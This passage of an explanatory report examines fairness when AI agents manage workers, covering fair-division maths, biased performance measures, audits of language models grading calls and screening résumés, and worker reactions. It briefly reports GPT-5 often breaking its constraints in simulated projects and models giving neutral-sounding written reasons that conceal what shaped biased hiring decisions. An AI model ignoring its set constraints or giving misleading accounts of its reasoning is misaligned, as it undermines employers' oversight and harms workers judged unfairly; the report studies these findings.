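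Equal selection rates would mean 47 promotions from each group if the total stayed at 94. Group B has only 30 people who would succeed, so at least 17 of its 47 would fail, and at least 13 good candidates from group A would not be promoted. An employer might accept this if it thought its own past treatment of group B had caused the gap. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, where law or policy may call for them.

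An employer cannot choose between these options from the data alone. The data can show how many mistakes each rule produces and who suffers them, but not how a missed promotion compares with a humiliating failure, or which group ought to carry the risk. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way of resolving the conflict. The data are also incomplete, because nobody learns how the people who weren't promoted would have done. An employer can therefore only estimate the 60 and the 30, mostly from workers whom earlier managers chose to promote.

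The answer should probably depend on the decision. In dismissals for poor work, a false positive is a competent person who loses her job. It would be hard to justify exposing her group to a higher risk of this so that dismissals can be equally precise across groups. Equal false positive rates look like the least an employer should aim for in dismissals, though promotions leave more room for argument.

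Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of tests can certify that a manager is fair. If the data on two groups differ at all, a manager can pass every test and still fail one that isn't on the list, even when the base rates are equal. This is because each test compares one average, and any limited set of averages misses some differences. Their standard is very strict, because it counts every difference between the groups, including ones nobody would mind, such as a longer average journey to work. They also find that well-chosen tests shrink the largest difference that could remain. An employer can therefore learn a good deal from testing a system, but should distrust a vendor who offers proof that it is unbiased.

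### Dividing the work

Promotions are rare, but a project manager assigns tasks every day. In a team of eight, the groups are also too small for these statistics to mean much. Fair division, a branch of mathematics, compares individuals instead of groups, and two of its standards suit assigning tasks.

An assignment is envy-free if nobody would prefer a colleague's bundle of tasks to their own. If *v*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ) is the value that worker *i* puts on worker *j*'s bundle, then for every pair of workers

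*v*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*X*ⱼ)

The maximin share is the value a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the tasks into bundles, one per worker, and receiving the worst bundle. In symbols, with *P*₁ to *P*ₙ as the bundles,

*μ*ᵢ = max over all divisions of the smallest *v*ᵢ(*P*ⱼ)

Suppose the hospital project has four tasks left that would help a person's career, and both available workers value them the same way: designing the new booking screen at 8, training the reception staff at 5, testing at 4 and writing the user guide at 1. The fairest division puts the 8 with the 1 and the 5 with the 4, so each worker's maximin share is 9. If the manager gives the stronger worker the 8 and the 5, the other worker gets the 4 and the 1. That worker's total is 5, below the maximin share of 9, and they envy their colleague, who has 13.

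Two people who value tasks in this additive way can always get their shares if one divides the tasks and the other chooses, but with three people there is sometimes no division that gives everyone their share. In *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the best guarantee known for any number of people is 7/9 of the share, which would be 7 in the example. They prove that in sufficiently large groups everyone can get very nearly the full share, and that a computer can find such a division in reasonable time. They also prove a matching result for chores, where each person wants as small a burden as possible.

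The maximin share has a serious weakness in small teams. If there is one important task and two workers, any division leaves one bundle empty, so each worker's maximin share is zero. The worker who gets nothing has then received her full share, though she has good reason to envy the other. A manager could correct this by counting several months of tasks together, so that the next important one goes to her.

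Strict envy-freeness is often impossible with tasks that cannot be split, so mathematicians also use a looser version, envy-freeness "up to one item". It allows a worker to envy a colleague if removing one task from the colleague's bundle would end the envy. The lopsided division above passes this test because, without the 8, the favoured worker has 5, the same as the other. An agent could therefore meet a recognized standard of fairness while giving one worker more than twice as much as the other.

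Pay can make up for a bad task, but equal pay does not by itself remove envy, because one person may have to put in more effort or take more risk than another for the same money. *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2025) studies an employer who assigns tasks and sets a payment for success on each. Each worker compares contracts using their own effort and chance of success. As long as the tasks are worth doing, an envy-free arrangement always exists, but it can be very expensive.

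In an invented case, success on a task is worth 100 to the hospital. An expert would succeed nine times in ten, but the effort costs her 45, so she needs a bonus of 50. A beginner would succeed only one time in ten, and the effort costs him 1. He could expect 5 from the task at a bonus of 50, so he envies the expert. A bonus of 10 would end his envy, but the expert would refuse the work. The only envy-free solution is to give the task to the beginner, which cuts the hospital's expected gain from 45 to 9. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that with one task and two workers, there is no limit to the share of revenue an employer can lose by ruling out envy. The loss becomes bounded once the employer tolerates a little envy.

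### How assignments turn into records

The lopsided division does more harm when the manager repeats it. Suppose an agent credits each worker with the value of the tasks they finish. After three rounds, the favoured worker has 39 points and the other has 15. The original difference in ability may have been slight, but the agent now sees that the favoured worker has produced more than twice as much, and chooses that person again for the next big task. The record is accurate, because the favoured worker has designed three screens and learned from the work.

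By the time of a promotion, the gap in ability may be real. If the early choices leaned towards group A, two groups that started out equally able could end up with base rates of 60% and 30%. A manager could then promote with equal error rates, and a check on that decision alone would miss the earlier unfairness.

*Performance-Support Bias and the Gender Pay Gap among Stockbrokers* (Madden, 2012) documents something very similar at two large US brokerages. Both paid trained brokers entirely by commission, under a formula that managers could not change, yet women's median pay was 18% lower than men's at one firm and 20% lower at the other. A prejudiced manager could still affect pay, because managers decided who took over a client's account when a broker left for another employer. In 1995, more than 2,700 departing brokers had accounts to pass on.

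At one firm, women were less likely to receive any of these accounts, and the ones they did receive tended to have earned lower commissions in the past. At the other, women received accounts as often as men, but smaller and less profitable ones. When a woman and a man took over accounts with the same sales history, they sold equally well. The differences also grew over a career, because brokers with more clients qualified for better office space and support staff.

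Madden did this work as an expert witness for women suing the firms, so the other side's reply matters too. The brokerages produced an analysis of account values that included every transfer, even those management had not assigned, and adjusted for each broker's commissions in the previous year. It showed no significant difference between women and men. Madden objected that the previous year's commissions already reflected earlier assignments. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to an AI manager that assigns work "on past performance". If the manager shaped that past performance, adjusting for it hides the bias. Both cases ended in settlements, and the firms adopted more standard rules for handing out accounts.

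### Can fairness be part of the agent's goal?

Masters and colleagues suggest envy-freeness and the maximin share as fairness tests for the manager agent's objective. Their effect depends heavily on how the designer includes them. If fairness is one weighted aim among several, the agent will sacrifice it whenever doing so improves speed or cost enough. A director with a deadline three weeks away is also likely to lower the weight on fairness just when the dull work is piling up.

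A fixed constraint is firmer. There are 16 ways to assign the four hospital tasks to two workers, and only two give each worker at least 9. The agent can still decide who designs the booking screen, but it can no longer give the same person both big tasks. The hospital loses time if the stronger worker would have done both much faster. The agent also has to obey the constraint, and GPT-5 often broke its constraints in the simulated projects.

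Finding the values 8, 5, 4 and 1 is harder, because the agent cannot observe what a task is worth to a person. If it guesses from past behaviour, a worker who has copied records for a year without complaint will seem to enjoy it. Asking people is better, although they have a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike the dull tasks. Workers don't need to supply numbers. Lin and colleagues show that an algorithm can reach nearly full shares in large groups just by asking people which of two bundles they prefer. However, their bound on the number of questions grows with the eighth power of the number of workers, so a real manager would need a rougher method.

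Even so, the proposal is worth adopting. It would have caught the 13-to-5 division if the designer had used the maximin share instead of envy-freeness up to one item, and if the agent had checked the total over months and not each assignment separately. But it protects workers only as far as the values in it are right.

### What the records measure

Managers want to know what a person contributes, but nobody can observe that directly, so they use substitutes such as a supervisor's ratings, the number of repair requests closed, or the hours logged. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) developed a way of examining such substitutes, which *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) applies to work. The quality being measured is called a "construct", and harm arises when what the employer records differs from it. In an example from the 2021 paper, a system uses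 past salary as a measure of an employee's quality, so it gives a lower rating to someone the employer underpaid.

The other substitutes have similar faults. Counting closed repairs puts technicians who get the hardest ones at a disadvantage, because they close fewer. Counting logged hours favours people who can stay late over people who finish their work early or have to collect a child. A rating is a manager's opinion expressed as a number, so it includes any favouritism.

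Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain, whose supervisors rated them on current performance and future potential. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to earn the top performance rating, but 28% less likely to earn the top potential rating. They were also 13% less likely to be promoted, and the potential ratings accounted for up to half of that gap.

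A good cashier may make a poor store manager, so strong performance alone doesn't show that the supervisors were wrong about potential. But women went on to outperform men with the same potential ratings, and they were less likely to leave the company. Women also did better on the detailed sales figures that the researchers had for some sales staff, which provide a check on the performance ratings. Benson, Li and Shue (2025) named two causes of the gap in potential ratings: stereotypes, and supervisors' efforts to keep men who might otherwise quit.

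Fairness tests cannot repair a bad measure, because they assume the recorded outcome is correct. If an agent treated those potential ratings as the correct answer, it could show equal error rates for women and men and still reproduce the supervisors' bias in full. Altering the data to look balanced does not solve the problem either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study, which typically compares employers' responses to matched applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

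### Deleting sex and race from the data

Hiding a worker's sex and race from the system rarely makes it unbiased, because other details carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls such details proxies and gives a person's name and browsing history as examples. At work, part-time hours, a gap in employment or a choice of words could also be proxies.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) shows that a résumé's wording can reveal a person's sex even after the name is removed. The researchers asked several language models to write German résumés from 30 real job profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names, half male and half female, and changing nothing else. They then removed the names, neutralized gendered job titles, and trained a simple program to predict the sex from the remaining words. It was right for 82.5%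 of the résumés by ChatGPT and 87.7% of those by Gemini, where chance would give 50%. The main clue was the word *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. The program could hardly tell whether the removed name was German or Turkish, so the wording did not reveal every trait the name suggested. The test also used small models that are now old. A program that can detect sex need not discriminate by it, but it could do so without any field marked "sex".

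Cleaning the data more thoroughly would not solve the problem. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ between groups, data with no trace of group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome at all. An employer can still clean the data partially, but the more the base rates differ, the more fairness it has to give up for the same predictive power.

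Ignoring sex can also prevent an employer from correcting a known bias. Benson and colleagues tried two alternative promotion rules on the retailer's data. A rule that ignored both sex and potential ratings nearly closed the promotion gap, but it chose people who performed worse afterwards, because the potential ratings contained useful information as well as bias. A rule that raised the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings closed the gap and improved predicted performance. An employer can use this second rule only if it knows which employees are women, and Benson and colleagues warn that supervisors might respond by marking women lower in advance. The employer also needs data on sex and race to check results with any of the group measures, though it can keep those data from the agent that makes decisions.

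### Human managers face the same conflicts

None of this mathematics depends on computers, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to "a system of human decision-makers". A department head who promotes 56 people from one group and 38 from another has also favoured one kind of equality over the others, probably without knowing she had a choice. She has never written down how many good candidates she would pass over to avoid one bad promotion, and her answer might change from day to day.

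Defenders of software can fairly reply that it at least lets people inspect the choice. With a scoring program, an auditor can read the threshold, count the errors in each group and work out what a different threshold would do. An employer can then defend its choice, or change it for everyone on the same day. By contrast, the brokerages' managers had handed out accounts unequally for years before the figures came out in a lawsuit.

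Only systems with a written rule have this advantage, and an agent built on a language model may not have one. When Luna recommended dismissal, nobody could have looked up how much each complaint counted. But an employer can check such an agent by giving it the same file again with only the worker's name changed, whereas a human manager would remember the first time. Andon Labs similarly gave its dismissal case to several models. The check is useful only if the employer runs it and lets someone else see the results. A worker who doesn't know the threshold or the error rates can't object any more effectively than one whose boss decides by instinct.

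## Do current AI models treat workers even-handedly?

The standard way to test a model for bias is to give it two worker records that are identical except for a name that signals group membership, such as "Michael" on one and "Priya" on the other, and compare its judgments. The design comes from experiments on human employers, notably one in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out matched résumés under different names. Since nothing else differs, a consistent gap between the judgments must come from the name.

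This paired test doesn't check whether the record itself is fair, which is a serious limit when the subject is management. At the two brokerages, managers showed bias in how they assigned accounts. A model could pass the test by judging the brokers' sales records the same way whatever the name, even though the managers' favouritism had shaped those records. Names are also an imprecise signal of race, because they suggest social class and familiarity too. When two models rated the names for one audit, one classed people with Hispanic names as born abroad in 70% of its ratings, and the other did so in 100%.

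### Scoring phone calls

The audit closest to a manager's daily work concerns call centres, where supervisors grade staff on how they handle customers, and the grades affect pay and promotion. Human graders usually check fewer than 5% of calls, but a language model can read every call's transcript and answer questions such as whether the worker greeted the customer.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested how 18 models grade contact center workers, using 3,000 real transcripts. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which makes this kind of grading software. They changed details that should not affect the grade, checked that the meaning of the conversation had stayed the same, and counted how often a yes-or-no verdict flipped. The results below are averages across the models.

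| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Name only, suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name only, suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
| Name and pronouns, suggesting another sex | 6.8% |
| Worker's past scores | 9.0% |
| Name plus religious expressions | 9.2% |
| Description of the customer | 9.6% |
| Name plus ethnic or linguistic cues | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

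Some of these flips are noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Claude Sonnet 4, the steadiest model overall, changed its verdict in 5.4% of altered pairs but 1.3% of exact repeats, so the alterations caused most of its flips. DeepSeek-R1 flipped in 10.9% of altered pairs and 9.0% of exact repeats, so most of its flips would have happened without the alterations.

A flip rate also doesn't show which group loses. Suppose seven verdicts in 100 flip when a man's name is changed to a woman's. If all seven turn against the woman, the software discriminates against women by seven percentage points. If four turn against her and three turn in her favour, the net gap is one point and the main problem is that the verdicts are arbitrary. Arbitrary verdicts are still unfair to the people they harm, but their effects tend to even out over hundreds of decisions, while the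 effects of a consistent bias do not.

The effect of coaching notes is the most troubling result for an autonomous manager, which would normally have access to a worker's history. A note such as "needs more empathy" is irrelevant to whether the worker greeted today's customer, yet notes of this kind changed about one verdict in six. They also shifted the scores for areas needing improvement by an average of 26 points out of 100. If the notes mostly lower workers' grades, an old criticism could keep leading to new low grades that seem to confirm it. An employer could avoid this by having the model grade each call without seeing the worker's history.

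Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. The eight models given such instructions improved by at most 4.2 percentage points, and one got very slightly worse. Larger models generally did better, but accuracy did not reliably predict even-handedness. GPT-4o matched human graders' answers more often than a version of GPT-5 mini did (83% against 81%), but it flipped more often (8.5% against 6.3%).

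### Separating bias from noise

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether AI agents discriminate when they act. They collected 7,909 decisions about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile came in six versions, with names suggesting a white, black or Hispanic man or woman. The decisions came from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In some runs the model decided at once. In others it first reasoned, staged a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or had the chance to ask for more information. Every decision was a single reply, and the models did not carry any of them out.

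The study is most useful for a mistake its researchers found in their earlier draft. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the gap between two runs on an identical file. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as substantial disparity. But six random numbers usually spread wider than two, and with normally distributed noise the expected gap is about 2.25 times as wide even if the model ignores names, so nearly all the apparent bias was an artefact. When they compared the six scores with six runs on an identical file, the median ratio fell to 0.88, which means that in a typical case changing the name moved the scores no more than running the same file again.

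A more sensitive test, which checked for groups that scored consistently lower across profiles, found one in four of 34 combinations of model, task and procedure, all in hiring. In all four, names suggesting white men scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the top group. In one of the four, Sonnet advanced 50% of the applications with white men's names and 65% of those with black women's names. That gap fails the four-fifths rule, although it comes from only 24 profiles.

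The results for the other 30 combinations do not prove neutrality. The hiring test had a 98% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 66% chance of detecting a medium one. Morla and colleagues also present their work as a measuring instrument, not a general finding about agents.

### Adding a real company

Tests that use bare profiles may also understate bias in a real office. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple hiring tests in which models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed little bias once the instructions warned against it. They then kept the warnings but added details a real recruiter would supply, such as the company's name and location, text about its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview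 rates differed by as much as 12% between groups. The gaps consistently favoured black over white candidates and women over men.

Removing the name did not fully solve the problem. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, the models responded differently to historically black colleges than to mostly white ones. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, since it gave neutral-sounding grounds for lopsided decisions. A worker who asks such a system for reasons could therefore get a sensible explanation that omits what influenced the decision.

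Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about one group, did the same for another, and used the difference to find a direction **u** that separates the two. Any new activation **v** has a position along that direction, written ⟨**v**, **u**⟩. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions, the edit amounts to

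**v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*)**u**

If texts about men average 3 on this scale and texts about women average 1, the edit moves every text to 2 and leaves the rest of its content unchanged. It cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. On a general knowledge test, two of the models scored less than half a percentage point lower after the edit, and the Gemma-3 models scored between 1 and 3.7 points lower.

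This is a better remedy than adding a line to the instructions, because the activation directions were derived from invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés. However, an employer that rents a model over the internet cannot access its activations, so it depends on the developer to make the edit. Like deleting sex from the data, the edit would also hinder an employer trying to correct a known bias against women.

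### Which way do the models lean?

Hiring studies disagree about which groups AI models disadvantage. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had several models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs, with experience, education, skills and names assigned at random. The researchers' summary in VoxDev, *AI in hiring*, reports that leading models favoured women and marked down black men with identical qualifications. A test of race alone or sex alone could miss that pattern, because black women and black men fared differently.

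In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found a slight preference for women and for non-white candidates generally. They suspect that developers overcorrected when training the models to avoid the opposite bias, but they have not shown this. In *JobFair* (2024), an older test of ten models, Wang and Wu found that seven were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare.

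The largest exception is a University of Washington study in which three models ranked résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time and women's names only 11% of the time, and never preferred a black man's name to a white man's. These figures show how often one group was favoured, not by how much. The study simulated screening with open-source models, according to Brookings' *Gender race and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. If Gaebler and colleagues are right about corrective training, models that received less of it might well favour white and male candidates, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

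Audits of the same model can reach conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive bias by sex and race, while the other found no bias on either but did find discrimination over pregnancy and political affiliation. *FAIRE* (2025) found that racial gaps were clearest on loose criteria such as "cultural fit" and personal traits. GPT-4o favoured Asian candidates, while the smaller GPT-4o mini slightly favoured white candidates in some professions. An employer therefore has to test its own model with its own instructions and files, rather than adjust for the direction of bias reported in a published study.

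### Who gets the work?

A project manager spends more time assigning tasks than choosing recruits. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 models distribute a long series of tasks among 12 recipients. The recipients were smaller language models of very uneven ability, and the tasks were mathematics problems and factual questions. Each task stood for an opportunity to work, so receiving more tasks counted as a benefit.

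The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one recipient gets everything. For *n* recipients, where *x*ⱼ is the number of tasks that recipient *j* gets and *x̄* is the average,

Gini = (sum of |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ| over all *j* and *k*) / (2*n*²*x̄*)

If three workers get six, three and no tasks, the sum is 24 and the coefficient is 24 / 54 = 0.44. The fairness score is 1 minus the coefficient, here 0.56. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to their cost, and the overall score is the fairness score multiplied by efficiency.

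| Who assigned the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, best of the 20 models | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), worst of the 20 | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put output ahead of equality, but their figures suggest that the models distributed work unevenly without gaining much efficiency. GPT-5 spread the work far less evenly than the fewest-tasks rule and was only about five points more efficient, while a crude rule that pursued efficiency scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 on that measure. Both rules beat all 20 models overall.

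This is partly because several of the strongest models gave reputation more weight than results. Each recipient came with a rating of its general ability, and these models kept giving work to the highly rated ones even when their returns were mediocre. Human managers do the same with graduates of famous universities. The set-up encouraged this because the models saw only the last three rounds in full. A manager with complete records might rely less on the ratings. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence rationale, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 but reduced efficiency somewhat.

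None of the recipients was a person, and real staff may not want more tasks. Still, the result suggests using a language model to understand the tasks and a plain rule to share them out, with the added benefit that an employer can read the rule.

Models seem to apply a different standard when they are the ones receiving a share. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. They told each model what the items were worth to it and which ones it had received, then asked whether its share was acceptable or, in other versions, whether it would swap. Agreement between the answers of seven models and those of 150 people on the same questions ranged from 55% to 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, scored 61%, less than the much smaller Phi-4.

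The models were stricter than the people. People accepted shares that met only a looser standard, such as the maximin share, about half the time, while the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did. People also sometimes made a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, which most models never did. We can infer little from this test about how a model would divide work as a manager, but it suggests that an agent would be poor at guessing what its staff will put up with. It might reject a workable rota as unfair, or fail to foresee that one colleague would take another's Saturday shift as a favour.

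### When several agents decide together

An employer may split a manager's job among several agents, with one assigning work, one scoring it and one recommending promotions. Small biases can then compound. Suppose 90% of group A and 85% of group B pass each of five successive decisions. Each decision satisfies the four-fifths rule, because group B's pass rate is 94% of group A's. After all five, however, group B's overall pass rate is only (85/90)⁵, or about 75%, of group A's, which is below the rule's 80% threshold.

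Interaction between agents could make the result worse than such arithmetic predicts. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, instructed agents to favour one group. When every agent received the same bias, the bias of the whole system could exceed the sum of the individual biases. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), from a research lab at the payments company Visa, reports bias in simulated financial decisions that the researchers could not trace to any single agent. The study covered credit scoring and income estimation, so it suggests that similar bias is possible in management but does not estimate how large it would be. Morla and colleagues saw no general growth in bias when a model staged a debate, but one model wrote both sides in a single reply, which only weakly imitates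 separate agents exchanging messages.

An employer therefore needs more than a certificate for each component. It should run the paired files through the whole process and compare the final decisions.

### Are human managers worse?

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often than matched applicants with black-sounding names. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research finding that women received fewer interview calls than men with equivalent résumés, and that evaluators rated female students less competent than male students with identical résumés. The retail chain's potential ratings and the brokerages' account transfers show similar patterns inside firms, though neither comes from a controlled test with swapped names.

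In a University of Washington study, 528 participants chose among male candidates of four ethnic groups, and they showed little bias when they had no AI advice. Study participants may be more careful than a recruiter who has to review 200 applications in an afternoon. Their choices without AI advice also don't establish whether they would stay impartial once software advised them.

One of the promotion rules that Benson and colleagues tried on the retailer's data supports the hope that rules can do better than managers. But it was a simple formula tested on past records, not a language model managing a store. Grading every call instead of one in 20 should also protect workers from being judged on two unlucky conversations.

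Judging by the evidence from names, several widely used models are probably less biased against black applicants and women than the employers in the older experiments, and some modestly favour them. The comparison is loose because the experiments on employers and the audits of models used different jobs, files and measures, and many of the models are already out of date. It also covers only hiring. For ratings, assignments and dismissals, the call-centre audit is the nearest thing to a test of real work, but flip rates alone cannot show which group lost. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether staff would face more or less bias if their employer replaced a manager with a model today.

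### One model, thousands of employers

Even if a model is less biased than the average manager, its widespread use may concentrate the harm on fewer people. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects one good candidate in five. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that always produces the same result for the same file, the chance is one in five, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

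Researchers call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. Han and colleagues warn that if many systems inherit the same rule for judging allocations, they may all reject the same ones. At work, this makes leaving a less effective remedy for a bad boss. A woman whose supervisor dislikes her accent can look for one who doesn't care, and a competitor gains a good worker by hiring her. But if the competitor's software has the same bias, she won't find a fairer supervisor there and the competitor won't gain a good worker.

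Reality lies between the two calculations. Human employers' mistakes are not independent, because employers share prejudices, and a black applicant in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment could not avoid discrimination by applying to another employer. Copies of a model don't always agree either. Their answers vary from run to run, and Karvonen and Marks found that a company's description of itself could change the bias unpredictably. This variation gives a rejected candidate another chance, but it also makes the decisions more arbitrary.

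A small bias in a widely used model can affect many people, yet be hard for any one employer to see. If the bias denies promotion to two in every 100 candidates from a group, a firm that promotes ten people a year will never notice. Across 100,000 candidates from that group, 2,000 people would miss a promotion. A regulator or developer with access to many employers' results could detect the bias and correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with thousands of separate managers. Until someone corrects it, the bias will affect more people with each new employer that uses the model.

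Buying models from different suppliers would help only if the models made different mistakes, but all seven models gave the same answer in Andon Labs' hiring replays.

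## Do workers see decisions by software as fair?

A worker who misses a promotion judges whether the decision was fair by the result, who or what made it, and any reasons she receives. She cannot see the model's error rates, so she may resent an accurate decision. She may also accept a biased one because software made it and she does not suspect personal dislike. Her judgment affects whether she stays, how hard she works and whether she complains.

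### What people look for in a procedure

In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) draw on research on workplace procedures to single out three qualities that make people regard a procedure as fair: consistency, accurate information and freedom from the decision-maker's personal biases. They also cite work on respectful treatment, candid and timely explanations, and the chance to take part in the decision.

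Software is more consistent than a human manager and doesn't hold grudges, but workers may dispute the information it uses. A time clock records to the second when a worker left her station, but not why. She can therefore think the system is impartial but lacks information about her job.

### Pick lists at Alibaba

The strongest evidence that workers welcome software comes from an earlier experiment, run in 2019 at a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) randomly divided the pickers, who are paid by the hour to collect ordered goods from the shelves. For 15 days, half of them scanned a barcode to get each list of items, apparently from an algorithm. The others got their lists from a person who seemed to have a say in who got what. The same rule actually assigned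 the lists in both groups.

The pickers who thought an algorithm was in charge rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a very large difference. They also worked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently, and the advantage lasted beyond the first day. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the gains were largest among workers more sensitive to fairness, which suggests feeling fairly treated caused at least some of the gains.

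Only 50 workers took part, although a second experiment with different pickers gave similar results. Before the experiment, pickers had taken a printed list from a pile on a table, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of having a person hand out the work. The distributor could look as if he was saving the easy lists for his friends, even though he had no power to do so. The workers' sense of fairness changed a great deal even though the assignments were equally fair.

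### Bad news from a machine

A pick list has little effect on a worker, but a manager also makes decisions that disappoint people. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people on how they react to good and bad decisions. Choi works at the University of Cambridge and Chao at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

In one experiment, 421 American adults imagined a dispute with a coworker over credit for a project. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute, and the participant either received a bonus or did not. People who got the bonus rated the manager and the AI about equally fair. People who did not get it rated the AI 0.53 points fairer on a seven-point scale. The outcome mattered much more than who decided, since missing the bonus lowered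 the human manager's rating by 2.35 points.

In two further experiments, people imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. They saw the AI as the fairer decision-maker when the penalty was dismissal, but not when it was a three-month suspension or when there was no penalty.

Most of these decisions were imaginary, and people may react more calmly to reading about a dismissal than to losing their own job. In one experiment, though, the decision meant a little real extra work. Choi and Chao had 218 students click on dots as they appeared on a screen. They told every student, regardless of score, that an AI or a research assistant had found their score unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more practice rounds. The students thought the AI was fairer, mainly because it seemed unemotional. Those who thought the decision was fairer also tended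 to score higher in the final round.

In the last experiment, 1,092 people all missed a bonus, and some of those judged by the AI also read that algorithms can learn the biases of the managers whose decisions they copy. Choi and Chao's coefficients, which compare each group with the average of all three, imply that the AI scored about 0.29 points above the human manager without this reminder and about 0.16 points above with it. This drop was too small to rule out chance, so the figures support a weaker claim than Choi and Chao's conclusion that the reminder removes the AI's advantage.

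### Reduced to a number

Newman and colleagues found the opposite reaction in earlier experiments. They described the same personnel decisions to different people, changing only the decision-maker, and asked them to rate fairness from 1 to 7.

| Decision and participants | Made by people | Made by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting or laying off half a company's staff (199 working adults) | 4.92 | 4.21 |
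| A new policy on pay, promotions and layoffs (1,654 university employees) | 3.52 | 3.35 |
| Performance reviews of sales staff (197 students) | 4.35 | 3.87 |

In the first experiment, participants believed the algorithm took more factors into account than managers did, about 7.5 compared with 6.0, but gave less consideration to leadership, attitude and potential. In the performance reviews, employees could record a video explaining their achievements and difficulties, and the algorithm would assess it. Participants were still more inclined to feel that the process "would just reduce me to a number" when an algorithm ran it.

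The university study is the most realistic because the staff knew that changes to personnel practices were coming, although the policy was hypothetical and only about 16% of the employees invited took part. It found the smallest difference between decisions by human managers and decisions by an algorithm, 0.17 points. The criteria used to judge employees mattered slightly more than who applied them. A policy that emphasized hours worked and projects completed scored 0.28 points lower than one that emphasized leadership and attitudes.

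Adding a person did not necessarily make a decision seem fairer. In another experiment, 189 people read about a company that set bonuses by algorithm and let its human resources team adjust them by up to 10%. Newman and colleagues found that people still regarded this process as unfair. They saw it as fairer for the team to make its own decision, with the option of consulting an algorithm. The experiment did not test whether the team would correct mistakes.

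Google's engineers reacted similarly when the company's personnel analysts proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion. Management could show that the method was more efficient and just as accurate, but the engineers rejected it. As Newman and colleagues note, people who make such decisions also have a reason to defend their own role, so the episode is weaker evidence of how the people being judged react.

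These experiments are from 2020 or earlier, when participants probably pictured a calculating tool. An AI agent that reads a worker's explanation and replies to it might seem less reductive. But participants in the performance-review experiment knew that the algorithm would assess the video and still doubted that it could put a career in context.

### The bot that overruled Wikipedia's editors

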